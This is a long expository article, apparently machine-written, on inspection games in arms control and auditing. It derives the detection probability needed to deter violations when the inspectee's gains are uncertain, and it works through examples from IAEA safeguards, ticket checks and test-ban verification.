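# Inspection games with an unknown rival: how beliefs about the gains from cheating set the detection probability that deters it

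## What is an inspection game, and what detection probability deters a violation?

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which an inspector checks whether another party, the inspectee, keeps to a rule that it may gain by breaking. The inspectee acts strategically, so if it breaks the rule, it will choose the time and place that best hide the breach. The inspector can seldom check everything. The model grew out of arms control in the 1960s, and game theorists have since applied it to auditing, insurance, pollution control and ticket checks on public transport. Its standard example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects member states to check that they do not divert nuclear material to military use.

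In an inspection game, the hidden act is illegitimate, and the inspector's main aim is to prevent it, with catching the culprit secondary. In a 1972 document, the IAEA described this aim as deterrence "by the risk of early detection". Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, exclude two similar situations from the definition. They leave out quality control, because faults arise by chance and nobody is trying to conceal them, and military search, because a submarine that evades a destroyer breaks no rule.

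How great that risk must be depends on more than the technical side of an inspection system. Akira Okada points out in the foreword to the same book that an inspector who only wants to find a violation quickly can plan from detection probabilities alone, whereas deterrence also depends on political quantities, namely what the inspectee stands to gain and to lose. An inspector usually has to guess at these, but the calculation is easiest to follow if the inspector knows them, so that case comes first.

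### The payoffs and the threshold

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, sets out a small model of arms control verification. The inspectee, a state, either complies or violates. Each outcome has a payoff, a number that expresses how good the outcome is for a player. For the inspectee the payoffs are:

- 0 if it complies,
- −b if it violates and the inspector detects the violation,
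- d if it violates and the inspector misses it.

Both b and d are positive and are measured relative to compliance. If the agreement burdens the state, d already includes the relief from that burden. The inspector does best when the state complies, with a payoff of 0, and loses less from a detected violation than from an undetected one.

Two standard concepts let us use these numbers to predict how the players will behave. An expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

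Let p be the detection probability, the chance that the inspector detects a violation, if there is one, in time to respond. (Much of the literature writes it as 1 − β, where β is the chance of a miss.) A violator then loses b with probability p and gains d with probability 1 − p, so its expected payoff is

−bp + d(1 − p).

Compliance pays 0. The inspectee therefore does better by complying when

0 > −bp + d(1 − p).

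Moving the terms in p to one side gives p(b + d) > d, and so

p > d/(b + d).

The condition depends only on the gain ratio g = d/b, which is the gain from an undetected violation divided by the loss from a detected one. Dividing the numerator and denominator by b turns the condition into p > g/(1 + g), where g/(1 + g) is the deterrence threshold. When p equals the threshold, the inspectee is indifferent between violating and complying, and the usual convention is that it complies, for which Avenhaus gives a reason discussed below.

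Suppose a bus ticket costs 3 euros and the fine for travelling without one is 60. Compared with buying a ticket, a passenger who dodges the fare gains 3 euros if no inspector comes and loses 57 if one does. The threshold detection probability is therefore 3/(3 + 57), or 5 per cent. Avenhaus, who treats ticket control as a separate example, uses a different method and finds that the right frequency of checks is the fare divided by the fine, which is also 5 per cent here.

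Few treaties have such favourable terms. The table below gives the threshold detection probability for five gain ratios and a violator's chance of escape at each threshold. As an illustration, the last column gives the number of inspections needed to reach the threshold if each independently has a one-in-five chance of finding the violation.

| Gain ratio g | Deterrence threshold g/(1 + g) | Highest tolerable chance of escape | Inspections needed |
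|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 8 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 11 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 14 |

The last step, from 0.90 to 0.95, requires halving the chance of escape from 0.10 to 0.05. If inspections are independent, each halving takes the same number of extra visits, about three in this illustration. The last five points therefore take roughly as many visits as the first fifty. In practice they may take a good deal more, because inspections are rarely independent. If inspectors miss a hiding place on one visit, they will probably miss it on the next.

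Small errors in estimating the detection probability p also matter more when p is high. To deter a violation, the odds of detection, p/(1 − p), must at least equal the gain ratio g, and these odds rise quickly as p nears 1. If an inspector believes that a system's detection probability is 0.95 when it is really 0.90, the highest gain ratio the system can deter is 9 instead of the expected 19. An error of the same size, from 0.50 to 0.45, lowers that limit from 1 to about 0.8.

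Avenhaus reports that officials and political scientists have often objected to the assumption that a state might break a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus answers that the assumption is part of the method, not an accusation. To show that compliance is an equilibrium, an analyst has to work out what the state would get by violating the treaty.

### False alarms

The model so far has left out false alarms, but measurement errors can lead an inspector to accuse a compliant state. Let α be the false alarm probability, the chance that a compliant inspectee is wrongly accused, and let f be the inspectee's loss from such an accusation. Avenhaus assumes that f is smaller than b, so a false alarm harms the inspectee less than a correct accusation does.

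Compliance now pays −fα on average instead of 0. The condition becomes

−fα > −bp + d(1 − p),

and solving for p as before gives a new threshold,

(d + fα)/(b + d).

False alarms raise the detection probability needed to deter a violation because they make honesty less attractive. The increase is fα/(b + d), which shrinks as the gain from cheating grows. If a false alarm carries half the penalty of a true detection and happens one time in ten, the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.24 for a gain ratio of 0.25, and from 0.80 to 0.81 for a gain ratio of 4.

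A larger problem, which the formula doesn't show, is that p and α rise together. To miss fewer violations, an inspector has to raise the alarm on weaker evidence, and will then accuse more innocent inspectees. If the inspector never raises an alarm, α and p are both zero and the inspectee violates. If it always raises one, the inspectee is accused either way and complies because f is smaller than b. Avenhaus uses α₀ for the lowest false alarm probability, between these extremes, at which compliance is as good for the inspectee as violation.

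Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of missing a violation is (1 − α)¹⁰ and f is again half of b. Then α₀ is about 16 per cent for a gain ratio of 4 and about 27 per cent for a gain ratio of 19. With the same instruments, the inspector of the more tempted state must accept wrongly accusing it more than a quarter of the time when it complies.

### Inspector leadership

With false alarms in the model, compliance stops being an equilibrium if the inspector remains free to decide, case by case, whether to verify. Once it expects compliance, verification brings it nothing except false alarms, which cost the inspector something too. It would rather stay at home, and an inspectee that foresees this will violate. (What then happens between the two is the matter of a later section.)

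Avenhaus restores compliance by having the inspector move first. Under this arrangement, called inspector leadership, the inspector commits to an inspection plan and announces it credibly before the inspectee decides whether to violate. The plan is to always verify, with a false alarm probability that the inspector chooses. The best choice is α₀, the lowest false alarm probability that deters a violation, because a higher one would only add false alarms.

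At the threshold detection probability α₀, the inspectee is indifferent between complying and violating. In equilibrium it complies, a result Avenhaus calls surprising. If it violated at α₀, the inspector would raise the detection probability slightly, and compliance would then be strictly better. No stable outcome therefore has the inspectee violating at α₀, so α₀ can be treated as enough to deter a violation.

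An inspector can announce its plan without revealing when it will inspect. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016), the leader commits to a randomised schedule, so the inspectee knows the odds of a visit but not the date. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) applies the principle to nuclear-style safeguards, where the inspector makes deterrence possible by notifying the inspectee of its procedures beforehand.

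### Detection without punishment

In Avenhaus's model, the violator loses b whenever a violation is detected. This is a strong assumption about international politics, because an inspectorate may report a breach to a council of states that cannot agree on a response, or the evidence may convince only the inspector.

Let r be the response probability, the chance that punishment follows detection. If a violator that escapes punishment keeps its whole gain, it loses b with probability p × r and gains d otherwise. The earlier derivation goes through with p × r in place of p, and the condition for deterrence is

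p × r ≥ d/(b + d).

For a gain ratio of 4, the right-hand side is 0.8. If the response probability is 0.9, the inspector needs a detection probability of 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. If the response probability is 0.8, the inspector must be certain to detect a violation. If it is below 0.8, no detection system is good enough, because p cannot exceed 1. In general, with a response probability of r, inspection can deter violations only up to a gain ratio of r/(1 − r). If states punish half of all detected violations, that limit is 1. An inspector facing a gain ratio above the limit should spend additional money on making the response more certain, because better sensors alone cannot deter the violation.

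The ceiling depends on the assumption that an unpunished violator keeps the gain d. Some violations lose their value once they are public, such as a secret programme that others can match or sabotage once they know of it. Suppose exposure wipes out the gain even when no punishment follows. The violator then gets −b with probability pr, 0 with probability p(1 − r) and d with probability 1 − p, so compliance is better when p exceeds d/(d + br). For a gain ratio of 4 and a response probability of one half, that threshold is about 0.89, which is demanding but possible, whereas no detection probability would deter a violator who keeps the gain when unpunished. An inspector setting a target therefore needs to know whether exposure alone would undo the gain from the particular violation.

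### Being inspected and being found out

To detect a violation, the inspector must look in the right place at the right time and recognise what is there. If it visits a site with probability 0.6 and a visit uncovers a violation with probability 0.75, the detection probability p is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. That is below the 0.5 needed for a gain ratio of 1, even though the inspector visits more often than not. Visiting every site with the same instruments would raise p only to 0.75, which is enough for a gain ratio of 3.

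Many models treat inspection and recognition as a single event. Von Stengel assumes that an inspection at the time of a violation always catches it, which is reasonable for a ticket inspector but doubtful for someone looking for an undeclared laboratory. A detection probability from such a model is therefore only the chance of inspection, and it must be multiplied by the chances of recognition and response before it is compared with the threshold. If each of the three probabilities is 0.9, their product is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, which deters a violation only if the gain ratio is no more than about 2.7.

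The chance that a violation is inspected depends on more than the number of inspections. Von Stengel's paper extends a game that Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, devised in 1962. The inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods, and the inspectee can see each one as it happens. Suppose there is one inspection for two periods, and the violator's gain from success equals its loss from being caught, so that g is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. Average coverage is also one half, but the formulas in von Stengel's paper give the inspectee an expected gain of one third of what a successful violation would bring, and no inspection schedule can lower it. This is because the inspectee knows, after an inspection in the first period, that the second will not be inspected. To limit this advantage, the inspector uses the inspection in the first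 period with a probability of only one third. A violation in that period therefore faces a risk of one third, well below the average coverage.

Avenhaus finds a related effect in a model of inspections at a single facility over a year. If the inspectee cannot observe the interim inspection, a smaller penalty is enough to make it comply. Keeping the timing of inspections secret can therefore partly make up for a treaty's weak penalties.

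### Whose estimate of p?

The inspectee decides whether to violate, so p is its own estimate of the detection probability. The true probability matters only so far as it shapes that estimate. Suppose g is 4 and the system detects nine violations in ten, but the state believes that it detects six in ten. The state will violate and will most likely regret it, and the inspector will have failed in its main aim even though the true detection probability was high enough to deter a violation. A state that believes the probability is 0.9 will comply even if it is really 0.5, for as long as the belief lasts. The values of b, d and r are also the inspectee's estimates, because its decision depends on the loss and the response it expects.

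Munich's public transport shows how the two estimates can differ. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines brought in only about half of what the ticket inspectors cost. In the equilibrium of Avenhaus's ticket game, fine revenue would equal inspection costs, and the city's actual figures roughly satisfied the rule of fare divided by fine. Avenhaus suggests that one reason for the shortfall is that habitual fare dodgers recognise the inspectors before a check begins. The people most inclined to cheat knew that their risk of being caught was lower than the average the operator could compute for all passengers.

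In inspector leadership, the announcement commits the inspector and also moves the inspectee's estimate of the detection probability closer to the true value. An inspector with a strong system therefore has good reason to show the inspectee how strong it is, as long as this doesn't reveal how to evade it.

### Where the theory came from

According to Avenhaus, the first serious attempts were studies that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) commissioned in the early 1960s. One was a 1963 report on statistical methods by Mathematica, a consulting firm in Princeton. Dresher's game dates from the same years. It was zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss, so no outcome can be better for both. According to von Stengel, Michael Maschler, a mathematician at the Hebrew University, dropped this restriction in 1966 and also introduced inspector leadership. The two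 changes are linked because a promise to inspect is worth making only if compliance can leave both sides better off.

Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, divide the later history by treaty. Until about 1968, researchers studied a ban on nuclear tests, mostly using game theory and paying little attention to measurement error. From 1968 to about 1985, they worked on problems raised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors had to judge from imperfect measurements whether nuclear material was missing, and researchers added statistics to their models. After 1985, new treaties covered intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons, and many thought nuclear safeguards had failed in Iraq and North Korea. Researchers then turned to the link between the technical and political aspects of verification. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir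 (2002), in *Inspection games*, survey the field as a branch of game theory that covers auditing and environmental monitoring as well as arms control.

An inspector that does not know the inspectee's payoffs must form a belief about them. The inspectee must then form a belief about that belief, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, avoided this regress by supposing that a lottery before play assigns each player a type, which fixes its payoffs and information. Every player knows the odds of the lottery but sees only its own type. A strategy then specifies an action for each type a player might be, and the ordinary notion of Nash equilibrium applies again, as Arrow (2001) explains in the memoir *John C. Harsanyi*.

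Harsanyi's idea is unlikely to have come out of ACDA's arms control programme, given the dates. He presented the first version in April 1965, and Arrow points to a forerunner from 1962, while the biographical entry *Harsanyi, John Charles* dates his consulting for ACDA, through Mathematica, to 1966–1968. Slantchev's lecture notes, *Games and Information*, trace Harsanyi's three papers to a series of studies that the US government financed. That may hold in a loose sense, because Harsanyi acknowledges a grant from the National Science Foundation, a government body, as well as one from the Ford Foundation. He certainly had contact with researchers who worked for ACDA. He thanks Maschler and Robert Aumann for discussions that improved the paper, which he was still revising in 1967. Maschler, Aumann and Richard Stearns did their own research on games with incomplete information under contract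 to ACDA between 1965 and 1968, and Aumann's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (1995) collects that work.

In an inspection game, a type is a set of preferences that the inspectee may have, and only the inspectee knows which type it is. A type affects the decision to comply or violate mainly through its gain ratio, g. A state that sees little use in the forbidden weapon may have a g of 0.25, while one that thinks its survival depends on the weapon may have a g of 19. An inspector who cannot tell them apart does not know whether deterrence requires a detection probability of 0.20 or 0.95.

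## How do beliefs about the rival's gains change the detection probability needed?

An inspector that does not know the gain ratio g can describe its beliefs with a probability distribution over the possible values. For example, it might believe that g is 0.25 with probability 0.70, 1 with probability 0.26 and 4 with probability 0.04. Let F(x) be the probability that g is at most x. In this example, F(0.25) = 0.70, F(1) = 0.96 and F(4) = 1.

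This section assumes that the inspector can commit to its plan. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, also assumed this, and assumed that the inspectee, having promised to do its duty, could not openly threaten to break its word. The second assumption fits a treaty fairly well, since a signatory can hardly answer an inspection plan by announcing that it will cheat. The inspector's commitment keeps the mathematics simple, because every type of inspectee knows the detection probability p and only has to compare it with its own threshold.

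### From one threshold to a share of types

As the basic threshold implies, a detection probability of p deters every type whose gain ratio is no higher than the odds of detection, p/(1 − p). The probability that the inspectee is one of these types is

F(p/(1 − p)).

With the beliefs above, a detection probability of 0.5 gives odds of 1 and deters 96 per cent of types. Raising it to 0.6 or 0.7 deters no further types, because none has a gain ratio between 1 and 4. The last 4 per cent comply only once the probability reaches 0.8. These percentages describe the inspector's uncertainty. There may be only one inspectee, and deterring 96 per cent of types means being 96 per cent confident that this inspectee will comply.

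If the target detection probability is set exactly at some type's threshold, any shortfall in punishment will lead that type to cheat. Suppose punishment follows only nine in ten detections. A detection probability of 0.5 then deters only as well as 0.45 would with certain punishment, the odds of being punished fall from 1 to 0.82, and the share of types that comply drops from 96 to 70 per cent.

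The detection probability needed also depends on who is uncertain. Suppose an undetected violation is worth 1 to a state, and the penalty is either 0.25 or 4, with equal chances. If the state does not know which penalty it would face, it uses the average, 2.125. Its gain ratio is then 1/2.125, or about 0.47, and a detection probability of 0.32 deters it. If the state knows the penalty and only the inspector does not, the inspector faces one of two types, with gain ratios of 4 and 0.25 and thresholds of 0.8 and 0.2. A target of 0.32 would then fail half the time, because the state acts on the actual penalty rather than the average.

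### Three rules for choosing the target

The most cautious choice is a worst-case rule. The inspector sets p at the threshold of the type with the highest gain ratio it thinks possible, excluding any type that no available system could deter. With the beliefs above, p is 0.8.

Under a share rule, the inspector chooses a confidence level, say 95 per cent, and finds the lowest gain ratio x at which F(x) is at least 0.95. It then sets p at x/(1 + x). Here x is 1, because F(1) is 0.96, so the target p is 0.5.

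An expected-loss rule takes account of the inspector's own losses. Avenhaus gives the inspector a loss of a from a detected violation and a larger loss of c from an undetected one, but leaves out the cost of inspection. Avenhaus and Krieger also leave it out, explaining that they have in mind an organisation such as the IAEA, whose budget and number of inspections are set by international agreement. Omitting the cost is reasonable when the question is how to use a given budget, but not when choosing a target, because if verification were free and never produced a false alarm, the inspector would make p as high as possible.

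So let K(p) be the cost of verification that reaches a detection probability of p. The inspector's expected loss is then

K(p) + [1 − F(p/(1 − p))] × [ap + c(1 − p)].

The first bracket is the probability that the inspectee violates, and the second is the average damage if it does. A higher p lowers the first by deterring more types and the second by catching more of the violations that still happen. The best target is the p above which extra verification would cost more than the damage it prevents.

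### A worked example with two types

The figures in this example are invented. The inspectee is either a low type, with a gain ratio of 0.25 and a threshold of 0.2, or a high type, with a gain ratio of 4 and a threshold of 0.8. It is the high type with probability m. The inspector loses 100 if a violation goes undetected and 20 if it is detected, and verification takes another 30p from its payoff.

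If the inspector chooses 0.2, it pays 30 × 0.2 = 6 for verification. The low type complies. The high type violates, and the inspector loses 20 with probability 0.2 and 100 with probability 0.8, which averages 84. The expected loss is therefore

6 + 84m.

If the inspector chooses 0.8, both types comply and the only loss is the cost of verification, 30 × 0.8 = 24. The two targets are equally good when 6 + 84m = 24, which gives m = 18/84, or about 0.21. The best target is 0.2 below that probability and 0.8 above it, so a change in belief from 20 to 23 per cent quadruples the best detection probability.

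A compromise might seem sensible near the cutoff, but it is never best here. Between 0.2 and 0.8 the low type complies and the high type violates, so the expected loss is

30p + m(100 − 80p) = 100m + (30 − 80m)p.

This is a straight line in p. If m is below 0.375, the line rises and the inspector does better by going back to 0.2. If m is above 0.375, the line falls, so the inspector should go all the way to 0.8, where the high type stops violating and the loss drops by a further 36m. Targets outside this range do no better. Above 0.8, more detection adds to the inspector's loss without deterring anyone else, and below 0.2, both types violate and the loss is at least 90.

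Using the average gain to set the detection probability leads to this bad compromise. When m is 0.2, the average gain ratio is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 4 = 1, which gives a threshold of 0.5, although neither type in the example has a gain ratio of 1. A detection probability of 0.5 is higher than needed to deter the low type and too low to deter the high type. The expected loss is 27, compared with 22.8 at 0.2 and 24 at 0.8.

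With other costs, the cutoff for m is the extra cost of the higher target divided by the average damage from a violation at the lower target. In the table, only one figure changes at a time.

| Change to the example | Probability of the high type at which the higher target becomes best |
|---|---|
| None | 0.21 |
| Verification costs 10p | 0.07 |
| Verification costs 60p | 0.43 |
| An undetected violation costs 50 | 0.41 |
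| An undetected violation costs 1,000 | 0.02 |
| A detected violation costs 60 | 0.20 |
| The high type's gain ratio is 19 | 0.27 |

The choice of target depends heavily on the damage from an undetected violation and hardly at all on the damage from a detected one, because four in five violations go undetected at a target of 0.2. If an undetected violation would be catastrophic, a 2 or 3 per cent chance of facing the high type is enough to justify the higher target.

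The last row is less intuitive. When the high type is more tempted, the inspector is less willing to deter it, because the detection probability needed rises from 0.8 to 0.95. At m = 0.25, the best target is 0.8 if the high type's gain ratio is 4. If the ratio is 19, the best target is 0.2, and the inspector accepts the high type's violations. A more tempted rival can therefore be a reason to inspect less, as long as its violations do no more harm than those of a less tempted one.

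The earlier result, that no intermediate target is best, depends on verification costs rising linearly. If each step towards certainty costs more than the last, as it does when independent visits each have the same chance of success, an intermediate target can be best. Suppose that verification costs 14.9 × ln(1/(1 − p)), which again comes to 24 at 0.8. With a high type of gain ratio 4, little changes, and the cutoff moves to about 0.25. With a high type of gain ratio 19 and m = 0.4, the best target is about 0.53. Its expected loss is 34, compared with 37 at 0.2 and 45 at 0.95. This target is too low to deter the high type, so the inspector is only trying to catch it often enough to limit the damage.

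### The average and the upper tail

Two types are too few to separate a belief's average from its upper tail, meaning the probability of very high gain ratios. The next table starts with the belief from the start of this section, now called belief A, and changes it in four ways. The inspector's costs are the same as in the worked example, with verification at 30p.

| Belief | Probability of g = 0.25, 1, 4 and 19 | Average g | Target from the average | Worst-case rule | 95% share rule | Expected-loss rule |
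|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70, 0.26, 0.04, 0 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.20, 0.76, 0.04, 0 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.70, 0.26, 0, 0.04 | 1.20 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.66, 0.26, 0.08, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| E | 0.54, 0.26, 0.20, 0 | 1.20 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Belief B moves half of the probability from a gain ratio of 0.25 to a gain ratio of 1. This raises the average gain ratio by more than 60 per cent, but the target detection probability stays the same under all three rules, because each target already deters the types that have become more likely.

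Belief C makes the top 4 per cent far more tempted to cheat and does not change the low and middle types. Only the worst-case rule's target changes. The share rule's target does not depend on how extreme the last 5 per cent are. The expected-loss rule's target stays the same because the example assumes that every undetected violation causes a loss of 100. That assumption is doubtful, since a state with more to gain from a weapon may also do more harm with it. If an undetected violation by the top type caused a loss of more than about 655, the expected-loss rule would raise the target to 0.95.

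Belief D doubles the probability of the type with a gain ratio of 4, from 4 to 8 per cent. This exceeds the 5 per cent that the share rule tolerates, so the share-rule target jumps to 0.8. The expected-loss target stays at 0.5 until the probability reaches 15 per cent, as it does in belief E. Beliefs C and E have the same average gain ratio, 1.195 before rounding, but an inspector minimising its expected loss should choose 0.5 under C and 0.8 under E. The same average can result from a small chance of an extreme rival or a larger chance of a moderately tempted one.

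A target taken from the average can also lead to a much larger expected loss. For belief B the target is 0.49, just short of the 0.5 that would deter the most likely type, and the expected loss is 63 instead of 17. Real beliefs are rarely concentrated on so few types, and with a smooth distribution, falling slightly short adds less to the expected loss.

At the other extreme, suppose the inspectee's threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The share of types deterred is then p. The share rule gives 0.95, and the expected-loss rule gives about 0.94 with the costs of the worked example. The worst-case rule requires certain detection, because the gain ratio has no upper limit. Although this belief is quite ordinary, an inspector that relied on the average gain ratio would have no target, because high ratios are not rare enough to keep the average finite.

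Averaging across several states causes the same problem. Suppose one state has a gain ratio of 0.25 and another has one of 4, and the inspector knows which is which. A uniform detection probability of 0.5 deters only the first. Probabilities of 0.2 for the first and 0.8 for the second have the same sum and deter both. Avenhaus and Krieger report a dispute about this at the IAEA. They argue that fixing a detection probability for a single state is equivalent to making an assumption about its gains and losses, but that this equivalence fails when several states have different incentives. When administrators tried to work with a purely technical figure anyway, the American statistician Carl Bennett said they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem".

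Of the three rules, only the expected-loss rule explicitly weighs the cost of the last few points of detection probability against the violations they prevent, though the share rule implies a similar trade-off. In the table, a 95 per cent share rule raises the target from 0.5 to 0.8 as soon as the type with a gain ratio of 4 has a probability above 5 per cent. The expected-loss rule would do so at the same point only if the loss from an undetected violation were about 340, more than three times the assumed figure. An inspector that prefers the simpler share rule should at least check whether it accepts that implied loss.

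### Leadership with incomplete information

*Inspector leadership with incomplete information* (Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir, 1991) addresses this problem by combining the leadership principle with Harsanyi's games of incomplete information. Okada recalls in his foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger's book that the work began in 1988 at the University of Bielefeld, where the economist Reinhard Selten had gathered game theorists, biologists and political scientists for a year and encouraged him and Avenhaus to collaborate.

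Later work takes one result from this research, the equilibrium at α₀ described earlier, in which an inspectee with known payoffs complies. Avenhaus and Okada attribute it to their discussion paper of July 1988, which has nearly the same title as the 1991 chapter and is probably an early version of it. They use subgame perfect equilibrium, a stricter form of Nash equilibrium that excludes threats a player would not carry out when the time came. Their 1992 restatement has one set of payoffs and hence a single α₀.

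Each type of rival has its own α₀, so the inspector has to decide which value to use. In the earlier illustration of false alarms, deterring a rival with a gain ratio of 4 took a false alarm probability of about 16 per cent, but deterring one with a ratio of 0.25 takes only about 2 per cent.

An inspector that cannot tell the types apart must apply the same alarm rule to all of them. If it sets the rule to deter a state with a gain ratio of 4, it will wrongly accuse a state with a gain ratio of only 0.25 about 16 per cent of the time. That is roughly seven times as often as under a rule set to deter that state alone. An inspector that leaves these extra false accusations out of K(p) will set its target detection probability too high.

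### Uncertainty about resources instead of gains

Some inspection games with unknown types do not concern deterrence. In *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources*, McCann and Dahan (2025) study an inspector that searches for contraband across a set of locations, each of which can hold a limited number of items. An adversary's type is the number of items it has to hide and the damage each would do. An inspector's type is the detection rates of its scanners, dogs and officers. Each side knows its own type and the probabilities of the other's possible types.

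The adversary in their game hides everything it has. It cannot choose to comply, so no detection probability would deter it, and a better inspection system only finds more. The game is also zero-sum. The inspector tries to maximise the expected damage value of the items it detects, and the adversary tries to minimise it. Uncertainty about the adversary therefore affects where the inspector should look and which equipment it should buy, whereas in the deterrence problem it affects whether a violation takes place.

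The effect of secrecy also differs between the two kinds of model. McCann and Dahan prove that the equilibrium strategies do not depend on the inspector's detection rates, so the inspector gains nothing by concealing them. In a deterrence game, an inspector who conceals a strong system can fail to deter a rival who would not have cheated had they known about it.

Both models estimate the value of information about the rival. McCann and Dahan use United Nations seizure records and container traffic to estimate that less uncertainty about drug shipments would let inspectors seize up to $20.04 million more in narcotics a year at ports in California and up to $7.38 million more in Florida.

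In the two-type example, knowing the rival's type is valuable because it prevents violations and saves inspections. An inspector that learned the type before setting its target would choose 0.2 for the low type and 0.8 for the high one, with an expected loss of 6 + 18m. The saving over the best uninformed choice is largest at the cutoff, where m is about 0.21 and an uninformed inspector is indifferent between the two targets. Knowing the type there cuts the expected loss from 24 to about 10. The saving falls to zero as the inspector becomes sure of either type.

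### Can anyone measure these beliefs?

This analysis requires a distribution of gain ratios, which specialists doubt anyone can supply. Avenhaus and Okada write that in many practical cases it is "impossible to estimate even ranges of these parameters". Avenhaus and Krieger concede that analysts can often estimate the payoffs only very roughly or not at all. For much of their book, they avoid the problem by assuming that a violation will occur and asking how to detect it as early as possible.

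A record of past compliance gives the inspector limited information about a state's gains from cheating. *Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter in a textbook by Avenhaus and Morton Canty, starts from the observation that inspectees comply in the vast majority of cases, which should surely influence what the inspector does. But most of that compliance took place under inspection. A state that complied when the detection probability was 0.8 may have a gain ratio of 0.25 or of 4, so the record does not show whether it would still comply if the inspector relaxed.

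An inspector can do much of the planning without any beliefs about the rival's gains. Avenhaus and Okada show that once the false alarm probability is fixed, the best statistical test is the same whatever the payoffs are. Similarly, von Stengel finds that the inspector's equilibrium schedule of visits does not depend on which violations the inspectee intends or on the rewards for them. The inspector does need the gain ratio to decide how high a detection probability to aim for.

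An inspector has to choose a detection probability without first measuring the rival's gain ratio, which is what the rival would gain from an undetected violation divided by what it would lose from a detected one. An inspector that chooses 0.9 has in effect accepted the risk that the ratio is above 9. Officials who would refuse to name a probability distribution for the ratio can still discuss whether a certain state's ratio is above 9. That discussion doesn't make their belief accurate, but it lets others challenge it.

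A rough range is often enough, because the effort needed grows slowly with the gain ratio. With the independent visits of the earlier illustration, each with a one-in-five chance of success, the number n needed to deter a gain ratio of g is given by

n ≥ ln(1 + g)/ln(1.25).

Deterrence requires 5 visits if the gain ratio is 2 and 14 if it is 20. Misjudging the ratio by a factor of ten never changes the required number by more than about ten visits. An inspector that can make the extra visits can tolerate this uncertainty, provided that the visits are independent.

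Avenhaus and Krieger give an example in which a wide range settles the question completely. Inspectors check a facility thoroughly at the end of each year, when any violation will come to light, and may add one visit at the end of one of the first three quarters. The state gains an amount d for every quarter that a violation stays hidden and loses b when inspectors find it. It complies if b/d is greater than the expected number of quarters until detection:

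- With no extra visit, a violation can last the full year, so b/d must be above 4.
- With one visit that catches half of all violations, b/d must be above about 2.67.
- With one visit that catches every violation already under way, b/d must be above about 1.83.

Suppose analysts can say only that the penalty is worth between two and three and a half quarters of undetected violation. This vague estimate is enough for the inspector because, throughout that range, the year-end check alone will not deter the state but one reliable visit will.

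The same approach works for the probability of facing a high type. Suppose analysts put m in the two-type example anywhere between 0.05 and 0.50. If the inspector chooses 0.8 and m is 0.05, it spends 13.8 more than it had to. If it chooses 0.2 and m is 0.50, it loses 24 more than it had to. The higher target therefore has the smaller worst-case loss. For a range from 0.01 to 0.30, the lower target has the smaller worst-case loss, about 7 compared with about 17 for the higher target.

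If each analyst instead estimates the probability m, the inspector can average the estimates, because the expected loss at either target is linear in m. Estimates of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60 average 0.25, which is above the cutoff of 0.21 and favours the higher target, even though two of the three analysts would have chosen the lower one. Averaging the types' gain ratios would not be sound.

Ranges for the cost of verification and the harm from an undetected violation do not always show whether m is above or below its cutoff. If verification costs between 20p and 40p, and an undetected violation does between 50 and 200 in harm, the cutoff lies between 0.07 and 0.55, and many plausible values of m fall inside that interval. The inspector can narrow the interval without learning more about the rival by better estimating its own verification costs and the harm an undetected violation would do. Trial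 inspections can help establish the costs.

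## What if the rival might comply anyway, or might violate whatever the inspector does?

The targets worked out so far apply to rivals that a high enough detection probability would deter, but some rivals do not respond to inspection. If a state has no wish to cheat, inspecting it produces only false alarms. A state determined to cheat will do so under any system the inspector can build, and the inspector can only hope to catch it. An inspector that may be facing either kind of state must first decide whether to attempt deterrence.

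Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, modeled this decision at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The model concerns the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which bars the United States and the Soviet Union from testing nuclear weapons underground with a yield, or explosive energy, above 150 kilotons. The inspector uses instruments to estimate the yield of each test and accuses the other side of a violation if the estimate exceeds a chosen level, the alarm threshold.

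### Three kinds of rival

Each test can end in one of four ways, because the state either complies or violates and the inspector either accepts the test or makes an accusation. Weissenberger defines the three types of rival by how each type ranks these outcomes.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrable type | Undetected violation | Accepted compliance | Detected violation | False accusation |
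| Violator | Undetected violation | Detected violation | Accepted compliance | False accusation |
| Complier | Accepted compliance | False accusation | Undetected violation | Detected violation |
| Inspector | Accepted compliance | False accusation | Detected violation | Undetected violation |

The violator would rather cheat and be caught than comply without being accused, so no detection probability can deter it. The complier would rather be falsely accused than get away with cheating. Weissenberger notes that this preference is stronger than it needs to be to guarantee compliance. A state that would rather get away with cheating than be falsely accused, but otherwise ranks the outcomes as the complier does, still always complies as long as cheating makes an alarm more likely.

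American policy usually assumed that the rival was the deterrable type. According to the *Executive Summary* of a 1988 test-ban monitoring study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, the usual working hypothesis was that a partner would cheat if it were confident of escaping detection. In Weissenberger's terms, that means assigning the deterrable type a probability of 1.

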